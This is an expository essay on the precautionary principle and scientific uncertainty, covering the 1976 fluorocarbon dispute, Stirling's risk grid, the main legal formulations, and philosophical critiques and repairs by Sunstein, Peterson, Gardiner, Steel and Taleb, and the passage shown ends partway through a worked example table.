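# Scientific uncertainty and the precautionary principle in governing risky technologies, including advanced AI

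## What scientific uncertainty is and what the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for governing technologies and activities that may cause serious harm, before scientists can establish whether they do. The mildest versions say only that a lack of proof does not justify inaction. The strictest prohibit an activity until its promoter shows that it is safe. Since the 1980s, governments have written versions of the principle into environmental treaties, food law and chemicals law, and the debate over it now extends to artificial intelligence. The usual alternative is risk-based regulation, which sets the strictness of a rule according to the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Supporters of the two approaches often agree about what is scientifically uncertain but disagree about what a government may do while it remains so.

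A 1976 dispute in the United States over spray cans is an example. Two years earlier, the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina had reported that fluorocarbons, the gases that pushed hair spray and deodorant out of the can, could break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, estimated that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually remove between 2 and 20 percent of the ozone, most likely about 7 percent. Nobody had observed any loss. As Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* explained soon afterwards, past releases should already have destroyed about 0.5 percent of the ozone, but natural swings of up to 5 percent either way would hide a loss that small.

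The academy's committee took this as a reason to wait. Two more years of measurement would narrow the doubt considerably, and the delay would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of one percent, which meant perhaps fewer than five additional deaths per year, over a century later. Time's *Ozone Alert* endorsed the advice. Yet within a month the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban fluorocarbon propellants in hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, and two other federal agencies soon followed with their own plans. The science had not changed in those weeks, but people could do without these products, and non-essential sprays accounted for over half of worldwide releases. Most European countries and Japan held off, and Resources called their attitude "more cautious", using the word to mean slow to regulate.

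### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

"The science is uncertain" can mean several things, and they call for different responses. Andy Stirling, a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex, separates them with a grid in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016). The grid's two dimensions are how firmly anyone can say what the possible outcomes are and how firmly anyone can put probabilities on them.

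| | Outcomes firmly known | Outcomes not firmly known |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities firmly known** | Risk: road accidents, familiar diseases | Ambiguity: whether genetically modified crops count as a benefit or a harm |
| **Probabilities not firmly known** | Uncertainty: a meltdown at a nuclear reactor | Ignorance: ozone loss from fluorocarbons, before 1974 |

Risk is the easiest condition to deal with because the events involved, such as road deaths and common illnesses, happen often enough for statisticians to count, and next year will probably resemble last year. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. *Keep it complex*, Stirling's 2010 article in the journal Nature, quotes Knight's remark that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all".

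Nuclear accidents show how easily people mistake uncertainty for risk. Meltdowns are a known danger, but their probability is hard to estimate. According to Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, regulators relied for many years on models that put a large radioactive release from a given reactor at less than once in 1,000,000 years. After the meltdowns at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, the observed rate was more than one in 4,000 reactor-years. Four meltdowns are a small sample, and a single tsunami set off three of them. Still, if the models had been right, even two such accidents in the history of the industry would have been very unlikely.

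In the ambiguity cell, the problem is how to judge the outcomes, including ones that have already happened. Two experts may accept every measurement taken in a field of modified crops and still disagree, because one is asking whether the crops are safe and the other whether they are worse than what we have now. Stirling also compared 63 studies that priced the health and environmental damage from different energy technologies. Many gave narrow error ranges or none, yet the results differed by many orders of magnitude across the studies, and a minister could have used them to support almost any ranking of the options. More data would not remove all of that spread, since part of it comes from choices about which harms to count and how to weigh them.

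Ignorance is harder to illustrate, because an example can be identified only once the ignorance has ended. Fluorocarbons are again the standard case. Industry valued them for being inert, and before 1974 nobody was asking what they did to ozone. By 1976 they had moved to the uncertainty cell, because ozone loss and its mechanism had been identified but the size of the loss could be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent. Stirling also classes mad cow disease as a case of ignorance, because its route of transmission was a surprise rather than a known danger that had been given too low a probability.

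Stirling offers the grid as an aid to thought, since real cases usually fall into several cells at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance in much the same way but has no category for ambiguity. Policy writers commonly use "uncertainty" more broadly, for any case in which nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a harm, its size, or both.

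### False positives and false negatives

A regulator deciding under scientific uncertainty can commit a false positive, or false alarm, by regulating something that turns out to be harmless, or a false negative by leaving alone something that turns out to be harmful. A simple calculation for the ozone case shows why any standard of proof must strike a balance between these errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that natural variation scatters readings of the ozone layer around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so about 95 percent of readings fall within 5 points of the true value. The regulator bans the sprays if a single reading shows a loss greater than a threshold *t*. If there is no real loss, the chance of a false positive is 1 − Φ(*t*/2.5), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If the real loss is *d*, the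 chance of a false negative is Φ((*t* − *d*)/2.5).

| Measured loss that triggers a ban | False positive, if there is no real loss | False negative, if the real loss is 0.5% | False negative, if the real loss is 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0% | 50% | 42% | 0.3% |
| Above 2.5% | 16% | 79% | 4% |
| Above 5% | 2% | 96% | 21% |

The standard gets stricter further down the table, so the regulator raises fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. Under the strictest standard, the regulator would fail 96 times in 100 to detect a loss as large as the one that had supposedly already occurred. The choice of row depends on how bad each mistake would be, so it is not a scientific question. Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error at once. If the scatter fell by half and the threshold stayed at 2.5, false positives would drop from 16 to 2 percent, and the chance of missing a 7 percent loss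 would fall from 4 percent to almost nothing. That was the academy committee's case for waiting, and it is a good one where the measurements really are coming and the harm done meanwhile is small. But for as long as a government waits, it accepts the whole risk of a false negative.

Scientists conventionally guard against false positives by not announcing an effect until chance is an unlikely explanation, which keeps errors out of textbooks. Regulators who adopt this convention without comment have chosen which error to guard against, and the choice favours the product. Stirling lists the neglect of false negatives among the recurring faults of official risk assessment. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, the philosopher Martin Peterson builds a preference for false positives into the precautionary principle itself.

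### From German air pollution law to Rio

Historians usually trace the principle to West Germany in the early 1970s, where lawmakers worried about dying forests and polluted seas began to restrict substances suspected of causing the damage before the evidence was conclusive. Its German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly means "principle of care in advance". According to Stirling, the principle matured in law through German environmental policy in the 1980s. In 1988, Konrad von Moltke described it to British readers as the "precautionary principle".

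The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) identifies the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, as the first international recognition of the principle. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea adopted a version to guide their control of pollutants. More states, including the United States, have accepted Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration than any other formulation.

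### What the three best-known texts require

Under Principle 15, states must apply "the precautionary approach" widely, according to their capabilities. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", the widely quoted second sentence bars using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from North America and Europe met in Wisconsin in 1998 to define the precautionary principle, and their meeting produced the Wingspread statement. According to the statement, "precautionary measures should be taken" whenever an activity poses a threat to people's health or to the environment, and scientists need not have fully established every link between cause and effect. The proponent of the activity, not the public, should carry the burden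 of proof. The statement also requires the decision process to be open and democratic and to examine the full range of alternatives, including not going ahead.

Under the Commission's guidance, officials may invoke the principle once they have identified a possible danger and a scientific evaluation, as complete as they can make it, has given "reasonable grounds for concern" without settling the size of the risk. Any measures they then take should be proportional to the community's chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with earlier measures. The measures should also be based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, remain open to review as the science develops, and be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

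The philosopher Neil Manson argues that every version of the principle has three parts, which are a damage condition (what harm counts), a knowledge condition (how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm) and a remedy. A similar scheme by Per Sandin adds a fourth part, called the command, which specifies whether the text permits action or requires it.

| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread | European Commission |
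|---|---|---|---|
| **Damage** | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment | Effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health that breach the chosen level of protection |
| **Knowledge** | Anything short of full scientific certainty | A "threat", with some causal links not fully established | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation |
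| **Remedy** | Cost-effective measures | "Precautionary measures", not specified | Anything proportionate, from a research project to a ban |
| **Command** | Rules out one excuse for delay | Requires measures; burden of proof on the proponent | Permits measures; the choice is political |

The command row matters most. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that a polluter can do nothing and still comply with the Rio wording, as long as its excuse is something other than scientific uncertainty, such as cost or indifference. This is slightly unfair to Principle 15, because they leave out its opening sentence, which tells states to apply the approach. But that sentence means little without the one that follows it, so their point mostly stands.

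The European Commission's text is also permissive, but in a different way. The Commission says that the absence of proof of cause and effect "should not be used to justify inaction", and that officials should take account of a minority scientific view if its holders are credible. But it also treats a decision to do nothing as a legitimate response, and leaves politicians to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

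Wingspread is the only one of the three that plainly requires measures, and it is also the vaguest about them. Turner and Hartzell point out that its main clause is passive, so nobody in particular has to take the precautions or pay for them. A precaution might mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, or setting money aside to repair it afterwards. Sandin's examples range from banning a class of flame retardants to checking for a life-vest under the seat. The word "threat" is also vague. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, every activity qualifies, but if officials must first have solid evidence, the principle does not apply to the uncertain cases it was written to cover.

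### Weak and strong versions

Under the weak version of the principle, as in the Rio Declaration, uncertainty alone is not a reason to postpone protective measures. Under the strong version, a possibly harmful activity must be restricted until its proponent shows that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement comes close to this strong version. The World Charter for Nature had come closer sixteen years earlier, stating that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The European Commission accepts the weak version and allows the strong one in some cases, where a precautionary measure may put the burden of proof on the producer or importer, but it insists that this "cannot be made a general rule".

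*Precautions & nature* describes the weak versions as ones "to which no reasonable person could object", and the strong ones as calling for a fundamental rethinking of regulatory policy. Rio is a weak version, so citing it does not justify a ban, and objections to the strong version, such as the charge that it is incoherent because precautions carry dangers too, do not apply to it. Much of the public dispute consists of people confusing the two versions in one of these ways. The strong version is less unusual than it sounds, because any country that requires approval before a product goes on sale, as most countries do for medicines, already treats the product as dangerous until the company has shown otherwise.

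### Precaution, prevention and risk-based regulation

Lawyers distinguish precaution from prevention. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* explains that prevention deals with dangers whose cause is known or whose probability can be calculated. Precaution deals with dangers that are less well understood. In the extreme case, *The Idea of Precaution* says, people may know only that the probability of damage is greater than zero. The same measure can be precaution at one time and prevention at another. Restricting asbestos is prevention today, but it would have been precaution before doctors established the link with lung disease.

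Hazard and risk are also easy to confuse. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while the risk it poses depends on who is exposed to it, how much, and how often. A fluorocarbon is the same hazard in a refrigerator as in a can of deodorant, but home refrigeration accounted for less than 1 percent of worldwide fluorocarbon releases in the mid-1970s. A rule based on hazard alone would have treated the two uses the same way.

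Risk-based regulation works from the second idea. Assessors identify the hazard, work out how its effects vary with the dose, estimate exposure, and combine the results into a statement of risk. In its simplest form the calculation multiplies the probability *p* of each outcome by its size *m* and adds up the products:

expected harm = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + *p*₃*m*₃ + …

The regulator then puts the strictest controls where the total is highest. This lets the regulator compare a small danger with a frightening name to a large, familiar one, and it exposes the reasoning to challenge. The method also leaves room for caution, as when toxicologists routinely set the permitted dose of a chemical well below the level that the data suggest is harmless. But under uncertainty nobody has reliable values for *p*, under ambiguity people dispute the values of *m*, and under ignorance some terms are missing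 from the sum without anyone knowing it. The European Commission responds by letting scientists assess the risk as far as they can and leaving precaution to the officials who manage it afterwards. Stirling objects that precaution then comes too late, because the assessors have already decided which outcomes, options and doubts to look at.

### The rival principles

Opponents of precaution have proposed principles of their own. The proactionary principle, which the philosopher Max More formulated in the mid-2000s, starts from the freedom to innovate. Those who want to restrict a technology must justify the restriction and count the benefits it would forgo. Under the more modest innovation principle, which industry groups began to promote in Brussels in the 2010s, officials should assess how any new rule they consider would affect innovation.

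The proactionary principle and the innovation principle differ in what Sandin calls command, much as the strong and weak versions of precaution do. The proactionary principle assigns a burden of proof, as the Wingspread statement does, but places it on the opposite side. It is therefore incompatible with the strong version of precaution, since under uncertainty neither side has the evidence to meet that burden. Under the innovation principle, officials should weigh effects on innovation, but the principle does not dictate the result. This makes it compatible with the Commission's guidance, which already requires officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.

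Stirling, a committed defender of precaution, dismisses both rivals as lobbying by particular industries, but this describes their sponsors and doesn't address the false-positive problem. His better argument is that precaution redirects innovation rather than stopping it. Technologies can develop along several paths, and restricting one helps others, as limits on nuclear power have helped renewables. How well this answers the critics depends on the available substitutes. Spray cans had several alternative propellants, though the cheapest was highly flammable.

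## Philosophical arguments over whether the precautionary principle can guide action

If a possible harm is enough to justify banning fluorocarbon sprays, it is also enough to justify banning the cans that replace them, because their propellant is flammable. Critics generalize from this problem to argue that the precautionary principle is either trivial or impossible to follow. They consider the weak version trivial because it says only that scientific uncertainty is not by itself a reason for inaction. The strong version, they argue, is impossible to follow because it prohibits both a possible danger and any precaution against it that carries risks of its own.

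The charge that the weak version is trivial is the easier one to answer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), calls it a truism, yet he also cites a 1998 poll in which nearly one in five Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. Organised interests exploit that demand for certainty. The weak version is worth writing into a treaty because so many people reject it. But officials can't use it to decide which measure to take, and anyone who wants that guidance has to defend a stronger version.

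### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein's argument against the strong version has four steps:

1. Officials must regulate any activity that poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.
2. Regulation itself poses possible risks to health, safety or the environment.
3. By the same rule, therefore, officials must not regulate.
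4. Inaction leaves the original risk in place, so the rule forbids that as well, along with every half-measure.

The second step needs the most support. Some rules take away a benefit. Long testing, for example, keeps dangerous medicines off the market but also delays good ones. Other rules lead people to use a substitute, so a country without nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein adds that large expenditures are themselves bad for health.

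His best example is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of over $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives this would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year, or about $40 million to $1.8 million per life. A precautionary official would presumably accept the higher estimate and tighten the standard. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the expense could close local water companies and leave people to dig wells in regions where arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more, so the stricter standard might also cause arsenic poisoning.

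Sunstein claims that the precautionary principle gives no guidance. This differs from the familiar complaint that precaution costs too much, because a principle that would bankrupt a country could still guide its decisions.

Sunstein's argument is sound against the version of the principle he describes, but it depends on that version requiring only minimal scientific plausibility before the duty to regulate begins. At that level, almost any measure has some alarming side effect. If officials had to show more, often only the danger or only the side effect would meet the standard. For example, there might be good evidence that arsenic causes cancer at low doses and only a guess that water companies would close, or the other way round. Sunstein has shown that a usable principle must set a standard of evidence and apply it to the precaution as well as the danger, but he hasn't shown that no such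 principle exists.

### Why people overlook the problem

Sunstein argues that the strong principle gives no guidance, and that many people think it does because they see only some of the risks. People feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new product may do and ignore the benefits they would forgo. Many also believe that nature is benign. Vivid dangers come to mind more easily than dull ones, so plane crashes worry the public more than heat waves do. People focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. They also consider one problem at a time and miss a rule's effects elsewhere in the system.

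The philosopher Steve Clarke (2010), in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, used this explanation against Sunstein, who had by then expanded it into a book, *Laws of Fear*. If bias hides the risks on one side of a decision, we can apply the principle without being paralysed, because we never see the conflict. Bias would also distort cost-benefit analysis, the method Sunstein prefers, since biased people would be listing the costs and benefits. Sunstein therefore needs evidence that biased people make worse policy with the principle than with cost-benefit analysis, and Clarke says the book offers none.

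Clarke is right about the gap, but his point helps defenders of precaution less than it seems to. A principle that works only because its users overlook things will produce whatever policy the most vivid danger suggests. Clarke thinks a longer argument against the principle, based on evidence about how far people can correct their biases, has good prospects. Cost-benefit analysis may have an advantage in correcting those biases, because officials who use it are expected to write down the considerations against a precaution as well as those for it.

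### Peterson's impossibility theorems

Sunstein's objection concerns what happens when officials apply the principle. Peterson's objection, in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), is more abstract. He proved that no rule for choosing actions can be even modestly precautionary and also satisfy certain other conditions on rational choice. The conditions use only rough comparisons, such as "more likely" and "worse", because the principle is meant for cases where nobody has reliable numbers. Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to call for precaution.

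| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strict precaution | Prefer the act less likely to have a fatal outcome. If two acts are equally likely to have one, treat them as equally good. |
| Covariance | Other things equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better. |
| Refined precaution | Prefer the act less likely to have a fatal outcome, provided the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. |
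| Archimedes | If a worse non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for it exactly. |
| Dominance | Never prefer an act to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens. |
| Total order | Any two acts can be ranked or judged equal, and the rankings are consistent: if *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, then *x* beats *z*. |

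The first theorem is that strict precaution conflicts with the combination of covariance, dominance and total order. For example, two vaccines may be equally likely to kill, but one more often causes a fever where the other causes only a headache. Strict precaution ranks them as equally good, whereas the one with fewer fevers is better according to covariance.

Few defenders of precaution would insist on that tie, so the second theorem matters more. It shows that refined precaution conflicts with Archimedes, dominance and total order. Suppose vaccine A gives 60 percent of people a headache and nearly all the rest a fever, and kills 20 in a million. Vaccine B splits headaches and fevers about evenly and kills 10 in a million. B therefore causes more fevers but fewer deaths. Archimedes implies that some reduction in deaths exactly balances the extra fevers. Suppose this reduction does, so the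 two vaccines are equally good. But A is twice as likely to kill, so refined precaution implies that B is better, which is a contradiction.

Peterson keeps the other conditions and gives up precaution. In a shorter statement of the case, *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007), he defends dominance with the example of a pill that might cure you, has no side effects and is already paid for, so you may as well take it. His example against precaution is a London drug trial of March 2006, in which an experimental antibody left six healthy volunteers critically ill. He argues that doctors should have dosed the volunteers one at a time, but that they should not stop testing drugs on people. He would keep precaution as a rule about belief, so that those running a trial expect a new drug to be dangerous and plan accordingly. He rejects the further claim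 that everyone must believe a product is hazardous until someone proves it safe. Many people already think genetically modified food is safe, and he asks why they should change their minds without a reason.

### The reply and the argument over trade-offs

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts Peterson's proof but disputes its premises, mainly the Archimedean condition. Peterson introduced this condition for the theorem, whereas dominance and total order are standard in decision theory. The condition assumes that a change in the chance of a fever can make up for a change in the chance of a death. Anyone who supports precaution because they think some outcomes are too bad for any ordinary benefit to outweigh has already rejected that assumption. The contradiction therefore shows only that this view of precaution conflicts with the Archimedean condition.

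Boyer-Kassem also faults Peterson's wording of refined precaution, which compares only the likeliest fatal outcome of each act. His example is a leaking nuclear plant that can be repaired in two ways. To put numbers on it, suppose method Y kills the repair team in one situation, with a 10 percent chance, while method X kills them in eight different situations, with a 4 percent chance each. Peterson's condition favors X because 4 is less than 10, but X is fatal 32 percent of the time, and no sensible advocate of precaution would choose it. The framework also needs a complete list of possible outcomes, so the theorem does not cover ignorance.

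Peterson replied in the same journal, and Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, drops dominance and total order and allows for outcomes that nobody can compare in value or likelihood. He limits refined precaution to acts with a single catastrophic outcome each, so the leaking plant example no longer applies. He assumes only that, in at least one pair of acts, the one with the markedly higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable, instead of assuming the Archimedean condition. This almost immediately contradicts refined precaution, which rules out any such pair.

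Under Stewart's version of the theorem, a defender of a strict precautionary rule has to believe that no ordinary benefit, however large, justifies a noticeable increase in the chance of catastrophe. Hardly anyone believes this if a single death can count as a catastrophe. Governments, for example, raise speed limits knowing that more people will die. The belief is defensible if catastrophe means the end of civilisation. The theorem therefore counts against using a strict rule for everyday hazards, but has much less force against a rule limited to the very worst outcomes.

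### Gardiner's conditions for worst-case reasoning

Those who want to repair the principle generally limit its scope, and golden rice is a useful test of how well that works. Scientists engineered it to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, about half of whom die within twelve months. Opponents of genetically modified crops fear ecological damage or harm to health on a scale nobody can estimate. Sunstein uses the case to show that the strong principle forbids both growing the rice and banning it.

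Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), starts from maximin, the rule that tells you to compare the worst outcome of each option and pick the least bad. Used everywhere, it gives silly advice. Offered a choice between a gamble paying 15 or 5 and another paying 7 or 6, it takes the second to gain a single point in the worst case. Gardiner therefore borrows restrictions from the philosopher John Rawls and adds one of his own. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, maximin applies only if

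- nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes,
- the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees,
- the other options have unacceptable outcomes, and
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Hair spray in 1976 fits Gardiner's rule fairly well, since the ozone loss might have been grave and few people would have suffered much from switching to a pump. Golden rice fails the second condition, at least for a family whose children are going blind. It also fails because the guaranteed minimum must be tolerable, and the present level of vitamin A deficiency isn't. A well-fed European shopper, who has little to gain from the rice, might judge it differently. Gardiner's rule doesn't specify whose gains count, which may be most of the dispute over a technology with worldwide effects.

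Gardiner's conditions are also open to the old objection that they make the principle trivial. If the gains hardly matter and the possible loss is unbearable, nobody needs a principle to know not to take the risk. Gardiner can answer that people do get such cases wrong, and that the conditions show them what to argue about. He says the real disagreement about climate change is over whether the conditions hold.

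Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, is more open to maximin than he was to the strong principle, and lists pandemics and artificial intelligence among the cases where it might apply. But he sees serious problems with maximin where removing the worst case would be very costly or risky, would eliminate large benefits or possible "miracles", or would create uncertain risks of its own. The paralysis argument applies again in the last case, since nobody can put probabilities on the new risks either.

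Maximin also may not capture what people mean by precaution. The Encyclopedia reports Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would do some harm to animals that drink there. Scientists hold three opinions, and the scores below put the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5.

| | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
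|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron acetate** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for treating the lake. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. That difference could be 5 points for treating the lake and 7 for neglecting it, so the rule favors treatment. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice, which I suspect would surprise many environmentalists.

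Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two reasons for attending to the worst case, which raises a further question about Gardiner's first condition. One reason is that nobody knows the probabilities. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. On the second view, a regulator could also be cautious about ordinary, measurable risks, and would have to decide how much extra weight to give bad outcomes.

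### Steel's proportionality

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel instead starts from the requirement that, whatever method a government uses to make decisions, uncertainty must not stop it from responding to a serious threat. This counts against any method that can't give an answer until numerical estimates are available, and Steel thinks cost-benefit analysis has often worked that way on climate change.

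In the rest of his account, Steel explains how to build a particular version of the principle. Each version specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a type of response. One example, which Boyer-Kassem quotes, calls for phasing out or significantly restricting an activity when a "scientifically plausible mechanism" links it to catastrophe. The response must then be proportional, which Steel takes to mean consistent and efficient. *Consistency* means that the version used to justify a measure must not also rule it out. *Efficiency* means that among the measures that pass this test, officials should choose the one that does the least damage at the least cost.

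Steel's consistency requirement responds directly to Sunstein, who showed that a rule triggered by any possible harm prohibits everything. Steel agrees and rejects that rule, raising the threshold for applying the principle until it no longer prohibits every measure. In the case of climate change, there is a plausible mechanism by which carbon emissions could lead to catastrophe, but Steel argues that there is none by which a moderate carbon tax could.

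The test rules out a simple ban on golden rice. A rule strict enough to prohibit the crop because of a speculative harm to health would also prohibit withholding it, since the harm from vitamin A deficiency is well established. Greenhouse tests followed by small field trials would probably pass, because a delay does less harm than a ban and the trials reveal some of the dangers. Efficiency then depends on whether vitamin capsules or other vegetables would prevent the deficiency at lower cost. If they would, banning the rice would do less harm, and a ban might pass after all. The answer therefore depends on facts about nutrition programmes, which seems right.

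The weakness of this approach is that the levels of harm and evidence that trigger precaution are adjustable. An official who wants a ban can look for a combination that supports one, and an industry lawyer can look for a combination that doesn't. Steel's requirements rule out contradictory versions of the principle but don't determine which of the others to use. They also fail to settle cases where the evidence on the two sides is equally good. If planting a crop and not planting it both threaten famine by plausible mechanisms, every version either rejects both options or gives no guidance on either, and uncertainty has produced the paralysis that Steel's first rule forbids. Efficiency could decide between them, but only with estimates of cost and effect that may not exist.

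### Taleb's ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors gave the principle a narrower and much harsher form in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They would apply it only to ruin, meaning a harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, such as the collapse of the world's ecosystems. They leave local harms, including most of the dangers of nuclear power, to ordinary risk management.

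The case for treating ruin separately is that you can't average it out. A business that loses money one year can recover the next. If an activity carries a chance *p* of ruin each year, the chance that ruin has happened within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the annual probability of loss, *p*, is one in 10,000, the cumulative probability is about 1 percent after a century, 10 percent after a thousand years and 63 percent after ten thousand. However small *p* is, the total approaches certainty if the exposure never ends. The activity passes a cost-benefit analysis each year, because the benefits of one more year outweigh a tiny chance of loss, and so it continues until the loss occurs. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that no benefit can justify such a risk, and that its promoters must carry the burden of proof.

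A technology that adds a small, constant yearly risk of ruin does make ruin certain over an infinite time, but ruin is already certain over that time because humanity runs some natural risk, from asteroids for instance. The technology should instead be judged by how much it changes the expected time until ruin. If the natural risk were one in 100,000 a year, we could expect about 100,000 years, and a technology adding one in a million a year would shorten that to roughly 91,000. A technology that lowered the natural risk would lengthen it. A decision therefore has to compare the risk of ruin from using a technology with the risk from forgoing it. Treating ruin as infinitely bad makes that comparison impossible, because the expected loss is then infinite either way.

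Stewart describes a cleaner version of the principle, from Paul Bartha and co-authors including Steel, which puts avoiding catastrophe first and weighs ordinary costs and benefits only afterwards. This version makes it possible to compare options, but unless some cut-off applies, a difference of one in a trillion in the chance of catastrophe would override every other consideration.

Taleb and his co-authors use genetically modified crops as their main example of a ruinous technology. They argue that traditional breeding makes small changes, which farmers and natural selection test locally over many generations, whereas engineers move genes between distant species and companies plant the resulting crops across continents within a few seasons. On this view, golden rice should not be planted, regardless of its benefits.

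Genetically modified crops meet the conditions only in part, at best. Some do spread beyond the farm, and a gene that reaches wild relatives is hard to remove. But for *Transgenic crops in natural habitats* (2001), Michael Crawley and colleagues planted modified and conventional rape, maize, sugar beet and potatoes in twelve British habitats and followed them for ten years. The modified plants were never more invasive or longer-lasting than the conventional ones. The experiment tested genes for resisting herbicides and insects, and a gene for surviving drought might behave differently. Still, Taleb's paper doesn't explain how a plant that does slightly better in the wild would lead to global ruin.

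The concern about planting one variety everywhere is better founded, but it has little to do with genetic engineering. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 percent of the American maize crop because most of the country's hybrids shared the same weakness. Those hybrids were conventionally bred, so a ban on genetically modified crops would not have prevented the loss.

Taleb and his co-authors reply, in a passage Sunstein quotes, that the absence of observed harm "does not show absence of hidden risks", because nature is richer than any model of it. That is true, and it is a reason to introduce modified crops gradually and keep old varieties. But it is too strong as a reason for prohibition, because no experiment could rule out hidden risks, and the same reasoning applies to radiation-bred plants, new irrigation schemes and the decision to go without modified crops in a warming climate.

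### Fanciful catastrophes

All three repairs depend on being able to dismiss far-fetched dangers. Otherwise, anyone can defeat a precaution by inventing a catastrophe that it might cause. Neil Manson compared precaution with Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of hell is supposed to make belief in God prudent. But it is also possible that some other god punishes believers. Likewise, a treaty to limit carbon emissions might prevent a climate disaster, or it might cause an economic slump that ends in nuclear war. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, the arguments for and against the treaty cancel out.

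The usual remedy is a minimum standard of plausibility. Gardiner asks for "realistic" outcomes, and Steel's example requires a scientifically plausible mechanism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik would judge a threat by the standards scientists apply to any untested hypothesis, such as whether it fits what they already know, whether it has precedents and how precise it is. He adds that a plausible threat need not be probable. That makes sense, since the principle is for cases where nobody knows the probability, but it leaves officials with a long list of plausible threats and no way to rank them.

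Another remedy is to ignore any probability below a fixed level, say one in a million. But the result then depends on how you divide up the risk. A thousand chemicals that each carry a chance of disaster just under one in a million would all pass, though together they carry a chance of nearly one in a thousand.

Supporters of a plausibility standard seldom mention that it does nothing about ignorance, the condition in which many advocates think precaution is most needed. The threat to ozone would have failed all of these tests before Rowland and Molina published a mechanism, and passed them easily afterwards. The standard works well under uncertainty, but under ignorance regulators have to rely on monitoring, gradual introduction and the ability to reverse course, none of which requires anyone to name the catastrophe in advance.

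### What the surviving versions require of a regulator

A regulator who accepts these criticisms can still be precautionary, but has to name the harm and its mechanism, decide how much evidence is enough, and then look for harms from the proposed measure by the same standard. In the arsenic case, this means studying how small water companies would respond to the measure as well as the effects of arsenic.

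The response should match the strength of the evidence. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence justifies research, somewhat stronger evidence justifies telling the public, and even stronger evidence justifies controls. Bans are appropriate mainly when people would give up little, as with hair spray, or when a credible harm would spread too far to be reversed.

Many decisions need no special principle even when the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein points out that a regulator should adopt a rule that costs $100 million if its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, because the benefits exceed the cost at either end of the range. The hard cases are those where the range runs from clear gain to clear loss. For these, Stewart offers a two-step procedure that keeps some precaution without ignoring trade-offs. The regulator first discards any option that isn't the best under at least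 one credible estimate of the probabilities, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected value under the least favourable estimate.

Suppose experts put the chance that a new chemical is harmful anywhere between 1 and 20 percent, and the regulator scores the options like this:

| | If harmless | If harmful | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | −12 |
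| **Restrict** | 6 | −20 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| **Ban** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

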